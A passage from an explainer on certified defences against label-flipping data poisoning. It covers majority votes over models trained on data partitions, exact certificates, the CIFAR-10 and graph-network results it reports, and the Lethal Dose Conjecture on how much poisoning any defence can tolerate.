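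altered labels, where the brackets mean rounding down. If ties go to the rival, $n_2$ counts as one vote higher.

The guarantee holds whether the flipped labels are chosen or random, but it reflects the worst case. Suppose one wrong label is enough to change the vote of any of the seven "car" models. An attacker who flips one label in each of three "car" parts will change the result. Three random flips among the nine equal parts would hit three different "car" parts only 29% of the time.

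In practice, one wrong label often won't change a model's vote. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculate how many label flips each model can withstand, then find the fewest flips that would change the majority. If changing the result means changing three "car" votes, and the easiest three take 4, 5 and 6 flips, an attacker needs at least 15 flips, so the prediction is safe against any 14.

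### How many altered labels certificates cover

Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, cite an earlier result for CIFAR-10 in which the training set was split into 1,000 parts of about 50 images each, and the predictions of models trained on each part were combined by vote. For half of the test images, the vote provably stayed correct under any 392 label flips, or 0.8% of the labels. With 1,000 parts, this method can never guarantee a correct vote against more than 500 flips.

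Using more parts raises that limit but leaves each model with less data. Gosch and colleagues found that this made the method nearly useless for graphs with few labels. On one graph with seven classes, dividing the labels into 281 parts left each model with only four labelled nodes on average. Even with 80 parts, accuracy was close to 40%, compared with 79% for a single model. Adding predicted labels within each part raised accuracy to about 80%.

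Mohgaonkar and colleagues question whether so many parts are necessary. On CIFAR-10, they could guarantee that half of the correctly classified test images would withstand 219 label flips with ten parts, but only 173 with 1,000 parts. These figures can't be compared directly with the 392 flips above because the models were different. With a single model and no division into parts, they could certify some test images against as many as 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels.

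These certificates are exact only for infinitely wide networks, which behave like simpler models that researchers can analyse mathematically. For real networks, they are approximations that improve with width. The researchers also used image features learned without labels, so the guarantees don't cover an attacker who alters the images.

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, conjecture that if learning to classify an input takes at least $n$ clean samples, the number of poisoned samples any defence can tolerate in a training set of $N$ is at most proportional to $N/n$. With $N/n$ poisoned samples, a random draw of $n$ contains one on average. They proved the conjecture for several simple classification problems, but not in general.

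If the conjecture is true, voting among models trained on separate parts of the data is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, and the main way to improve it is to use models that learn from fewer samples. Wang and colleagues did this by training on varied copies of each image. This doubled the number of altered samples that the vote could provably withstand on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on a set of traffic signs, without reducing accuracy.
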